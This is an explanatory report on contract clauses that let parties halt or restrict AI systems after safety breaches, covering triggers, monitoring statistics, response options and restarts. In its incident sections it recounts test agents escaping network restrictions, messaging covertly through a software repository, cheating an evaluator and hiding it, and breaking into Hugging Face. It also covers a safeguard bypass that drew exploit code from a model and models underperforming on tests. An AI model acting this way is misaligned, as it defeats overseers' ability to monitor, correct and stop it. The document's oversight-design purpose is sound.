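# Contractual rights to halt or restrict an AI system after a safety breach

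## What a safety-triggered control right is

A safety-triggered control right is a term in a contract or governance agreement that lets a named party restrict or stop an AI system once monitoring shows that the system has crossed an agreed safety limit. For example, a contract might let the customer suspend an agent if the logs show that it has acted outside the systems it is allowed to use. The suspension would last until the agent passes the tests listed in the annex. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own through tools such as software accounts, a browser or a payment service.

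A control right is the authority to decide whether a system runs, runs with limits or stops. The customer in the clause above holds a contingent control right, because it may use its authority only after a stated event. No contract covers every situation, and the party entitled to decide what it leaves open holds the residual control right. For most commercial models, that party is the developer, the company that trains the model and usually controls its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own products or work.

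### The parts of the clause

*AI Circuit Breakers in Legal Contracts* (National Law Review, May 2025), a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs for commercial clients, is an early practical account of such clauses. Its "AI circuit breaker" pauses or overrides a system that acts unpredictably, exceeds an acceptable level of risk or falls below a minimum standard of performance. The breaker may be an automatic mechanism built into the system, or a contractual right for the provider, the customer or both to step in. The firm lists what the parties have to negotiate: trigger conditions, consequences, repair work, payment, restart and liability. Because the note was written for ordinary software buyers, a high error rate can trigger the breaker as readily as a danger to people can. A safety clause also needs terms on evidence and on how long a suspension may last, which have no separate entries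 in the firm's list.

Suppose a freight company runs an agent that books lorries, and the contract limits the agent to the booking platform and the company calendar. The agent then opens the payroll database. The trigger is the condition that must be met before the holder of the right may act, in this case access to any other system. The access is also a safety breach, meaning an event, behaviour or measured value that the contract names as outside the agreed limits, whether or not anyone is at fault, so the freight company doesn't have to show that its vendor was careless.

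The party invoking the right has to show that the access happened. A fact is verifiable if a party can prove it to a court or arbitrator. An entry in a tamper-proof access log probably meets that standard, but a dispatcher's feeling that the agent has been behaving oddly does not, even if the vendor's engineers privately share it.

The contract also sets out the permitted response. This may be a full halt or only a restriction, which is anything short of a halt, such as removing a tool, a group of users or a particular use. Here it might be enough to remove the agent's database password and let it keep booking lorries. A duration term sets when the suspension lapses or becomes permanent. The restart condition is what someone must show before the system may resume, such as five hundred test bookings in which the agent accesses nothing off the list. National Law Review's note suggests audits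 and testing for this purpose. It also advises the parties to agree beforehand who investigates the cause, who pays for the investigation, and whether the system goes back to an earlier version in the meantime.

The remaining part of a control right is its financial terms. If the monthly fee stops when the agent stops, the vendor bears some of the cost of every halt. Otherwise, the customer pays for a service it isn't getting. Liability terms allocate losses from both the breach and the halt, including a halt that turns out to have been a mistake.

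A holder can choose not to use the right after a breach, which is called a waiver. It can also use the right for purposes other than safety. For example, if its partner has already made a costly commitment, a holder with a veto can demand better terms in exchange for lifting it. Economists call this hold-up.

### Termination, damages, switches and orders

Commercial contracts already contain ways of ending or interrupting a service. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard agreement for business use of its models, has several. Either side may terminate for the other's material breach, but only on 30 days' notice, and the other side can prevent termination by curing the breach within that time. This is far too slow to stop an agent that is reading the payroll tonight. Termination is also too drastic, since the freight company may want to use its agent again once the problem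 is fixed.

The suspension clause in the same terms comes much closer to a contingent control right. Anthropic may suspend all or part of the service if it reasonably believes that there is a risk to the service or an attack on it, or that the customer is breaking the law or the usage rules. It must make reasonable efforts to give notice, and to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the problem is resolved. It is not liable for the customer's losses during the suspension. The clause therefore has a trigger, a holder, a response, a loose restart condition and a liability rule. The customer has no equivalent right, though it can stop sending requests or terminate for convenience. None of the triggers names misconduct by the model itself, which would have to qualify as "a risk to" the service. Squire Patton Boggs argued that ordinary suspension and termination rights give the parties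 too little clarity once an AI system misbehaves, which seems right for a customer under terms like these.

Unlike a control right, damages come only after the harm, when a court or arbitrator awards them. They are also often small. Anthropic's terms, for example, limit each side's liability to the previous twelve months' fees, except for some indemnities, and exclude lost profits and lost data.

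A technical off switch can stop an AI system, but it does not determine who may use it, on what evidence, or who is responsible if it is used wrongly. For this reason, the legal scholar Perez (2026) objects to the phrase "kill switch" in *The Law of Stop*. He argues that it presents a problem of allocating authority as an engineering problem. A contract can give a party the right to stop a system even if that party has no switch for it, and an engineer who has the switch may have no right to use it.

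A contractual control right binds only the parties who agreed to it, whereas a regulator's order rests on public law and needs no consent from the developer or its customers. On 12 June 2026, Perez recounts, the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring access on 1 July, after training a filter against the weakness the government had cited. The government had not published a trigger or a restart condition, but parties to a contract can agree on both in advance.

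### Why parties write such clauses

Parties write these rights into contracts partly because the law rarely provides them. Perez found a binding requirement to stop in only seven of forty AI-governance instruments, and he notes that authority to order a stop may rest on contract instead. In the United States, a July 2026 bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to suspend them. Congress has not passed it, and its $500 million revenue threshold would probably limit it to the largest companies, according to TechTarget, a trade publication. TechTarget advises chief information officers to consider powers of intervention in their vendor contracts now.

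A clause also settles what happens when the parties disagree. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes "kill-switch" rights that let the customer suspend an agent at once "even if the vendor disagrees". Without such wording, a customer that has promised to use a service, or to pay for a minimum volume, may breach the contract by suspending the agent as a precaution.

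There is also harm that money cannot repair. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that control over irreversible decisions exists only if somebody can intervene before the consequences become fixed. This is a good argument for a right to stop over a right to compensation, but it is easy to overstate, because a halt doesn't undo messages the agent has sent, payments it has made or records it has altered. If the freight company stops the agent at the first payroll file, it protects only the files the agent has not yet opened. If opening the first file was enough to cause catastrophic harm, the right came too late, and the contract should have limited the agent's access instead.

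### Who can physically stop what

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain in which a developer trains a model, a deployer adapts it for a particular use, typically on a cloud company's machines, and a user obtains the output. The user knows best what the system is for but may not know about weaknesses that others earlier in the chain have already found. According to the paper, no one in the chain fully understands how the whole system works.

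Real chains are often longer. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026), a set of template contract terms for corporate buyers, covers vendors whose products rely on a third party's model. It includes cloud hosts and model providers among the vendor's subprocessors, the outside firms that handle the customer's data. The freight company may therefore have a contract with a firm that cannot switch off the model it sells.

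An AI agent consists of a model and the program around it. When a model "sends an email", it only produces a request, and ordinary software that holds the password to the mail account sends the message. Someone can halt the agent by stopping the model or disabling the program, and different companies tend to control the two. The table draws mainly on the sites of intervention that Perez identifies.

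| Party | What it can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's output, where the developer runs the model itself | The deployer's program, with instructions already issued |
| Cloud host | The servers that it supplies | The same program, restarted on another company's servers |
| Deployer | The agent's program and its access to tools and accounts | The model, for every other customer; the agent itself, by another route, if the deployer removes only one tool |
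| User | Its own use, and the agent if the deployer has given it a stop control | Everyone else's use |
| Evaluator | Nothing, unless a contract provides otherwise | The whole system |

Chip makers and electricity suppliers could in principle halt a system too, but cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need. A developer that has handed over a copy of the weights can no longer shut that copy down.

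An evaluator is an outside body that examines a developer's systems and reports on them. In this report, a supervisor is an evaluator that can also order a restriction or a halt. Examining a system, publishing findings and stopping the system are separate rights, and a contract can grant one without the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that today's evaluators can examine systems and issue warnings but cannot stop the systems.

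Anthropic may also suspend a customer whenever one of Anthropic's own vendors cuts off something the service needs. A cloud company can therefore halt the freight company's agent even if the two have never dealt with each other and the freight company has not breached its contract.

### Formal and real authority

A right on paper and control in practice can come apart. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. They model a superior who has the right to choose a project and a subordinate who looks into the options for her. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and the subordinate with probability $e$; each can raise the odds by working harder. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only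 the subordinate is informed, she approves what he proposes, because a blind choice of her own could easily be worse. If neither knows anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is

$$U = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E),$$

where $B$ is her profit from her favourite project, $\alpha$ is the share of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and $g(E)$ is the cost of informing herself. The subordinate has real authority with probability $(1-E)e$, although he has no right to decide at all.

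Here the freight company is the superior and its vendor is the subordinate. If the company can identify the cause of one alarm in five by itself, and the vendor can do so for nine in ten, the vendor's recommendation settles $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ of the alarms, even though the contract gives the whole decision to the company. How much this matters depends on $\alpha$. A vendor that loses revenue during a halt will tend to recommend carrying on, so $\alpha$ is low when carrying on is dangerous.

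The analogy fails for the remaining 8% of alarms, where nobody knows what happened. In the model, not knowing leads people to do nothing, which is harmless because no project has begun. An AI agent is already running, so doing nothing leaves it running. A contract can restore the safer default by making suspension automatic until someone explains the alarm, but some of those halts will be unnecessary.

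Aghion and Tirole also argue that real authority shifts away from a superior when there are too many matters to watch, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors must agree before any of them intervenes. A company with two hundred AI agents and a clause requiring the vendor's consent to every halt would meet all three conditions.

A superior who knows enough can always overrule a subordinate, but the holder of a right over an AI system may know enough to intervene and still lack the means. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of them nothing had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, legal authority was mostly what was missing for informational, economic and societal harms, while technical capacity was mostly what was missing for physical harms and for agents. These proportions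 are rough because language models classified the reports, but they suggest that a clause that only grants permission will help least with agents, which are the systems that most need stopping.

In the opposite case, a company is able to stop an AI system but doesn't know that it needs to. This happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face shut the intruders out of its own systems without knowing where they came from. OpenAI could have stopped the agents themselves, but it took another four days to trace the attack to them.

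Deployers cannot inspect a model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies that build products on someone else's model depend on the supplier's assurances about how it behaves and on access to information about its limits. The freight company can reduce this dependence by holding the agent's passwords itself and having the access logs sent to its own servers, where the vendor cannot edit them.

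## Defining and detecting the breach

A freight company that keeps its own copy of the access logs still needs to know which entry would entitle it to halt or restrict the system. A contract can define the breach by what the model can do, by what it has done, by an attack or misuse, or by a gap in the monitoring. The choice affects who sees the evidence and whether anyone can prove the breach to an arbitrator. Perez treats what evidence justifies a stop, which he calls the epistemic trigger, as a separate design question from whose knowledge counts.

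### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | Who tends to see the evidence first | Can the holder prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A model scores above an agreed mark on a named test of hacking skill | The developer, and any evaluator that it lets run the test | A high score, yes; a low score proves little |
| Observed behaviour | An agent opens a database that is not on its list | Whoever keeps the logs | An action, usually; a motive, rarely |
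| Security or misuse incident | An intruder copies the weights, or a user gets round the safeguards | Often the victim, who may not know the source | The event, usually; its origin and importance, later or never |
| Failure of monitoring | The logs stop arriving, or the vendor refuses access | The party that was owed the evidence | Yes, often from delivery records alone |

Many capability thresholds originate in if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to add stated safeguards to a model, or hold it back, if the model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Such thresholds usually appear in safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these frameworks are voluntary, and a developer can rewrite its own. A customer that borrows a threshold should therefore copy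 the wording into the contract, or at least specify the version by date.

A model can cross a capability threshold without doing anything wrong. If the freight company's vendor moves the booking agent to a new model that can find software flaws unaided, the clause applies before the new model books any lorries.

The effect of a doubtful test result depends on whether the clause says "tests show that the model can" or "tests cannot rule out that the model can". Such a result leaves the system running under the first wording and restricts it under the second. Several developers worked to something like the second standard in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that these developers released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

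There is a good reason to prefer the stricter "cannot rule out" wording. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, builds on an economic model by Bergemann, Koh and Morris in which a capable agent can imitate a weaker one, but a weaker agent cannot fake skills it lacks. A high score is therefore strong evidence of ability, while a low score may come from underperformance. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. But almost any capable model fails this standard if the contract doesn't define it further, so the parties need to name the test, the score and the margin of doubt they will accept.

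Behavioural triggers work best when they describe an action rather than a motive. The freight company can prove that its agent opened the payroll database, but it would struggle to prove that the agent "attempted to deceive", because the log records what the agent did and experts may disagree about why. The developer may also hold evidence that the customer lacks, such as the text a model generates while working through a problem, while the customer may have the only complete record of what happened in its own accounts.

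*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, sets out warning levels for loss of control over AI, from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms of control. It also distinguishes between patterns that would be worrying if observed and documented evidence that they are occurring. A contract could use a scale like this to match the response to the severity of the behaviour, provided that each level refers to recorded events. Otherwise the parties would dispute whether a breach was Level 2 or Level 3 instead of whether it occurred.

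After a security incident, it is often possible to prove what happened well before proving who or what caused it. In July 2026, Hugging Face could show that somebody had broken into its systems, but OpenAI held the records that tied the intrusion to its own agents. Even when an event is proven, its seriousness may remain in dispute. Perez recounts that the US government based its June directive against Anthropic's models on a demonstrated way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Reproducing the bypass for an arbitrator might not have settled whether it justified a halt.

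A monitoring failure is the easiest of these triggers to verify. If the contract requires the vendor to deliver logs every hour and six hours pass without any, the customer doesn't have to prove anything about the model. The same is true if the developer turns away an evaluator who arrives for an agreed inspection. The other triggers also depend on monitoring, since an agent's behaviour can't set off a clause if nobody has recorded it. However, most gaps in a log have ordinary causes, such as a full disk or an expired password. A short grace period would deal with many of them. For example, a clause might allow two missing hours before it permits a suspension.

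Tian's distinction between monitoring and verification is useful in drafting all four. Monitoring, in his sense, produces evidence about a system, while verification concerns which claims someone can substantiate. If a vendor offers a customer a live dashboard but no right to keep or disclose the underlying records, the customer could watch a breach happen and have little evidence to show an arbitrator afterwards.

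### Precise and broad wording

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a precise level fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the exchange wrote this rule while everyone was calm. Applying the rule requires no judgement on the day, and anyone with a price feed can check whether the exchange followed it.

AI contracts have few measures as clear-cut as a share price, and a party that controls a measure can game it. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Similarly, if the trigger is access to an unauthorised database, a vendor can ask for permission to use every database at the start of the contract, and once it has that permission, no access is unauthorised. If the trigger is more than five "critical" alerts in a week, the vendor's engineers can avoid it by labelling the sixth alert "moderate".

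A precise list of prohibited acts can also miss dangers nobody anticipated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents in that incident turned a software repository into an improvised message board. Few lawyers would have listed this. A slightly more general condition, such as "communicates outside the permitted channels", would have covered it and still been easy to prove from the records.

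At the other extreme, a contract can allow a halt whenever a system poses an "unacceptable risk". This covers dangers that nobody foresaw, but the parties will disagree about what is unacceptable, most likely when a halt is expensive. A customer that regrets a minimum-purchase commitment may also claim an unacceptable risk as a pretext for avoiding a payment. The possibility that a party will use a disputed alarm as bargaining power bears on who should hold the right to halt.

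Some broad terms also apply too late. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the 40-expert Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, defines control as lost once people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. This definition is sensible for a scientific assessment but would be nearly useless as a contractual trigger, because the holder would gain the right to stop the system only once stopping it had become unreliable.

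Anthropic's commercial terms compromise by allowing a suspension when the company "reasonably believes" that certain risks exist. An arbitrator can then compare the belief with the evidence available at the time, and the holder doesn't lose merely because the danger turned out not to exist. Another compromise is to make the holder's powers depend on which clause it invokes. Events on a precise list could justify suspending the agent until it passes its tests, while a general safety clause could justify a 72-hour pause. The holder would have to give written reasons for the pause, which would lapse unless the holder found something on the list. The pause gives the holder time to investigate a new danger, and the time limit reduces what anyone can gain by abusing it.

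### What one alarm is worth

Even a clear trigger usually depends on a monitor that makes mistakes. Suppose that an AI service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are true breaches. The monitor catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions. It therefore raises 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, and the probability that any one alarm is real is

$$p = \frac{90}{90 + 999.9} \approx 8.3\%.$$

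The monitor wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent sessions, but innocent sessions outnumber breaches by almost ten thousand to one, so most of its alarms are false. This surprises people because a monitor that correctly clears 99.9% of innocent sessions sounds accurate.

An alarm that is probably false may still justify a halt. If $H$ is the harm that a halt would avert when the breach is real, and $C$ is the cost of halting, the holder should halt when

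$$pH > C.$$

With $p = 8.3\%$, the harm a halt would avert in a real breach must be at least $1/p$ times the cost of halting, or about 12 times. If stopping the freight company's agent for a day costs \$2,000, a single alarm justifies the stop only when that harm exceeds about \$24,000. A possible leak of the whole payroll probably passes this test, but a possible double booking doesn't. $H$ counts only harm that can still be avoided, so it shrinks as the holder waits.

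The result depends heavily on how common breaches are, which the parties seldom know when they sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations after the Hugging Face breach and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four in 141,000 is about 28 per million. At that rate, about 2.5% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, and the harm would have to be about 40 times the cost. The comparison is loose, because one incident may span several transcripts, the scan may have missed incidents, and evaluations differ from ordinary use. Still, it suggests that an assumption of 100 breaches per million is not absurdly low.

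A second check greatly raises the odds that an alarm is real. Suppose a person reviews each of the 1,090 alarms, confirming 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirming 5% of the false ones. The confirmed alarms then include 81 real breaches and about 50 false ones, so a confirmed alarm is real 62% of the time, and the harm need only exceed about 1.6 times the cost. This calculation assumes that the reviewer and the monitor make unrelated errors, but a reviewer who sees only the monitor's summary may well make the same ones. The agent also keeps running during the review unless the contract suspends it.

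The halting rule is more useful for drafting a trigger than as the trigger itself, because no arbitrator can verify that the probability of a breach was 8.3% at a given moment. The parties can work out beforehand which combination of alarms would satisfy the rule and write it into the contract, for example "one alarm confirmed by a reviewer, or three unconfirmed alarms from the same agent within an hour".

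### Checking again and again

Monitoring also repeats, which creates a separate statistical problem. Suppose that a system is behaving properly and that a daily safety check has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach. If the errors on different days are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in 30 days is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 78.5\%.$$

A customer with a right to suspend after any failed check would thus probably gain that right within a month, whatever the system did.

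Clinical trials met this problem decades ago. A data monitoring board, a committee independent of the people running the trial, examines the results several times as they accumulate, and can recommend stopping early if the treatment is clearly helping or clearly hurting patients. If the board applied the usual 5% standard at each of five equally spaced looks, a treatment with no effect would appear to have one at some point with a probability of about 14%. (Five independent tests would give 23%. The figure is lower here because each look includes the patients from earlier ones.)

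Statisticians therefore set a stopping boundary, a stricter standard of evidence for each look at the data, which keeps the chance of a false result over the whole trial at 5%. Stuart Pocock's 1977 boundary applies the same standard at every look. With five looks, the board needs a result that chance alone would produce less than about 1.6% of the time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 boundary starts with a threshold of about 1 in 200,000 at the first of five looks and relaxes to about 4% at the last. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed how to allocate the 5% gradually during the trial, so that the board need not fix the number of looks in advance.

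The simplest equivalent for the AI service is to cut the daily false-alarm rate to 0.17%, which lowers the risk over 30 days to 5% but makes the check less sensitive. If the check produces a normally distributed score and a breach raises that score by three standard deviations, the check detects the breach on the first day 91% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 53% of the time at 0.17%. If the breach continues and each day's score varies independently, the chance of detecting it within two days at the 0.17% rate is 78%. Reducing false halts therefore delays detection, which may be tolerable when an agent is overcharging customers but is not when it is deleting backups.

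The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which requires the strongest evidence at the earliest checks, would be a poor model for most safety clauses. It suits clinical trials because early results come from few patients and a board doesn't want to abandon a useful study over a fluke. But an AI agent can do its worst damage on the first day, when that boundary is least sensitive. A boundary like Pocock's, which applies the same threshold at every check, fits better. Trial boards also commonly accept weaker evidence for stopping a harmful treatment than for declaring a treatment successful. A contract can similarly set a low threshold for a brief pause and a high one for termination.

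Trials end, whereas a commercial service may run for years. If the chance of a false trigger is 0.17% a day, the chance of at least one over a full year is 46%. The contract should therefore set its tolerance for a stated period, such as one expected false halt every two years, and renew it when the period ends. Boards usually treat a boundary as a guide and weigh it against everything else they know about the trial. Automatic suspension under a contract is faster but leaves no room for this judgement.

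### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 shows how long a warning can go unrecognised when the developer holds the evidence. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the incident by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to isolate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, with no human directing the individual steps.

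OpenAI staff saw signs of this well before the attack. The early dates below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. Dates from 8 July onwards come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
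|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents reaching the internet without permission, and the company disallows the access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises another alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| Early July | The agents' traffic causes an outage; the people handling it rebuild the service without knowing about the message board |
| 8–13 July | The main attack takes place, reaching its height from 11 July |
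| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An internal OpenAI tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The breach was recognised seven or eight weeks after the first signs and 23 days after the June alert. Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising the panel's brief, write that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. They add that the agents set up a new message board within days of the early-July rebuild, once evaluations restarted.

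In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's blog summary has "should have" in the same place, as *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out. The difference might matter a good deal in a contractual dispute. By writing "should have", OpenAI goes beyond conceding that an earlier response was possible and comes close to conceding that it had enough evidence to make one.

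The rarity of real breaches is a weak excuse for the decision the on-call staff made in June. By then OpenAI had confirmed unauthorised internet access in May, and its staff had traced the new alert to agents using the message board to move around the network, so they knew the event had happened and were judging only how important it was. Pausing an internal test would also have been far less disruptive than shutting down a service that customers rely on, so even a modest probability of serious harm would have satisfied the halting rule. Most alarms are false, however, and nobody outside the company knows how many others the staff were handling.

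### Triggers that depend on the developer's interpretation

Suppose an outside party had held a right to halt these evaluations once OpenAI "determines that a safety breach has occurred". Going by the published dates, the right would probably have arisen on 20 July, a week after the attack peaked. If the trigger had been "any unauthorised internet access from a test environment", the right would have arisen in late May, more than seven weeks earlier. The evidence would have been the same, but the holder would not have had to wait for OpenAI to understand it.

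The way a developer classifies a breach can cause a similar delay. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue" and only later concluded that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven it. If a contract had separate clauses for security incidents and misconduct by the model, this could have left the rights holder with the wrong remedy, such as a right to new passwords but no right to halt the model. A safer contract would define the breach by the event, here unauthorised access to another company's systems, and restrict the system while the parties argue about the cause.

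Knowledge was also divided within the company. One team had seen the agents' activity in May, but the people who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the message board. A clause that refers to what "the developer knows" can therefore lead to a dispute over whose knowledge counts. The clause could specify that the developer knows whatever any employee or monitoring tool has recorded, and require the developer to send the record to the holder within a fixed time, without waiting for anyone to interpret it. Perez argues for something similar in public law, where supervisors and evaluators would have enforceable access to the evidence on which a stop must be based.

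Treating a raw event, such as unauthorised network traffic, as a breach will produce more false triggers, because such traffic often comes from a misconfigured server. These errors do less harm if a raw event permits only a light response. For example, the contract might let the holder of the right pause one test environment after any unexplained connection, but require evidence of an actual intrusion before the holder can halt every agent.

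OpenAI has since adopted an internal rule that relies less on someone recognising the danger. According to CyberScoop, staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work will pause automatically if the problem remains unresolved. Previously, the evaluation continued unless somebody decided to stop it. The word "unresolved" is the weak point, because on 27 June staff responded to the alert and decided that the test could go on. If that decision counts as a resolution, the new rule would have allowed the same outcome. An outside party with a contractual right to halt or restrict the system would want the contract to specify who may close an alert, on what written grounds, and how soon that party receives a copy.

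The holder would also want to know which monitors were running. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI tested its automatic review system on some of the agents' runs after the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The evaluation had been run with certain safeguards disabled to show the models' full capabilities. That is a legitimate reason to switch off a filter that blocks a model's answers, but a much weaker reason to run without a monitor that only watches. The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, lists monitoring among several layers that failed at once, along with network isolation, credential handling and the response. A contract can name the monitors that must run during dangerous tests and treat the absence of any of them as a trigger. The holder could prove that a monitor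 was missing even before the agents had done anything.

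## What the holder may do: restrict, halt and restart

The contract must specify how far the holder may go after a trigger occurs. If it allows only a full halt, a holder unsure whether an alarm is real must either shut down a service that people depend on or do nothing, and will often do nothing. If it also allows milder responses, the holder can act early, while the evidence is still weak.

### From blocking a user to withdrawing a model

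In *Deployment corrections*, an early systematic account of the options, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) drew on cybersecurity incident response to sort what a developer can do to a released model into five groups: restricting users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its features, barring certain uses, and shutting it down. They expected developers to act sooner if less damaging measures for customers were available. The table follows their groups but gives rollback its own row, though they treat it mainly as a fallback for customers.

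| Response | What it stops | What it leaves running | Cost to those who rely on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a user or group | Requests from the named accounts | The model for everyone else, including an abuser with a new account | Small, unless the block catches innocent users |
| Limit the rate | Fast or large-scale activity | Every kind of task, more slowly | Delays, and failed jobs at busy times |
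| Remove a tool or feature | One way of acting, such as database access | The agent, which may find another way | Loss of whatever depended on the tool |
| Bar a use | A named application, such as medical advice | The same model in every other field | Heavy in the barred field, none elsewhere |
| Roll back to an earlier model | Faults and abilities that came with the new version | Faults that both versions share | Weaker results, and breakdowns in software built for the new version |
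| Withdraw the model | New output on every server the holder can reach | Instructions already issued, and copies held elsewhere | Failure of every product built on the model, unless it has a fallback |

A rate limit is suited to harm that depends on volume. O'Brien and colleagues imagine agents running a destabilisation campaign against a small country. The developer responds by capping the number of prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. But a cap would do little against a model that can describe a dangerous pathogen in a single answer. They suggest that a filter should block such an answer automatically, because the damage is done once the user has the text.

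Exempting approved customers makes a restriction less disruptive but easier to get round. In another of the paper's cases, a company decides against keeping its approved customers connected because attackers could break into their accounts. Rolling back to an earlier version can also fail to remove the fault. If nobody knows what caused it, the earlier version may have it too, so the paper allows for withdrawing both versions.

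Developers have since made some restrictions much narrower. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, small AI systems that check each exchange for signs of danger. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead, so the restriction applies to one request rather than one user. Developers have also begun to restrict models before release. Perez recounts that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and confined the model to isolated test environments, while development continued. The 2023 paper dealt with models already released to customers, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a right that begins at release would not have covered that breach.

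### Where a stop does not reach

Every response in the table works only if the holder, or someone who must obey it, controls the machines. O'Brien and colleagues therefore confine their framework to models that a developer offers through an interface it controls, and regard the same restrictions as largely unenforceable once the weights are public. If a business partner holds a copy of the weights, they recommend a contract requiring the partner to carry out the developer's decisions. The developer must then rely on the partner's promise to stop the copy, which is worth much less without a right to check that the copy has stopped.

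A model may run on several clouds even if its weights never leave the developer's control. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, it restored its own services first and had to re-enable the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds separately. A contract can deal with this by listing every place where the system runs and requiring each host to confirm in writing that the system has stopped.

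An agent's work may also continue in other firms' systems after the agent is suspended. Suppose the freight company's agent has booked a lorry, and the haulier's software has assigned a driver. Suspending the agent doesn't cancel the booking, so the company needs a list of unfinished tasks, stored somewhere the agent can't alter, and a person whose job is to cancel them. A fixed list of things to switch off will also miss some. Perez had identified six places where someone can halt an agent, and he notes that the Hugging Face incident revealed a seventh, the shared software repository through which the agents were exchanging messages.

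Some services are dangerous to stop abruptly. Perez contrasts an escalator, which is generally safe to stop at once, with a chemical plant, where a sudden halt can cause the leak it was meant to prevent and trained operators have to shut down the equipment in the right order. An agent halfway through transferring a hospital's medication records is more like the chemical plant. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

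O'Brien and colleagues recommend that customers in such fields agree in advance on a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators. They admit that limiting the AI system's role from the start would sometimes be safer. Customers also need to rehearse the fallback, because staff who have not dispatched lorries by hand for two years may not be able to dispatch two hundred on the first morning.

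However, an orderly shutdown gives a misbehaving agent more time to do harm. The contract can reduce this risk by letting the holder stop the dangerous activity immediately and wind down the rest. The freight company could cut off the agent's access to the payroll database at once, accept no new bookings, and give a dispatcher an hour to complete or cancel the ones in progress.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

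The US government's June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models rested on public law, not a contractual right. The case is still useful to anyone drafting a contract because it shows how a restriction aimed at some users can end up applying to everyone, and how a restart can proceed.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 carried the classifiers and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report. According to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government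 standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

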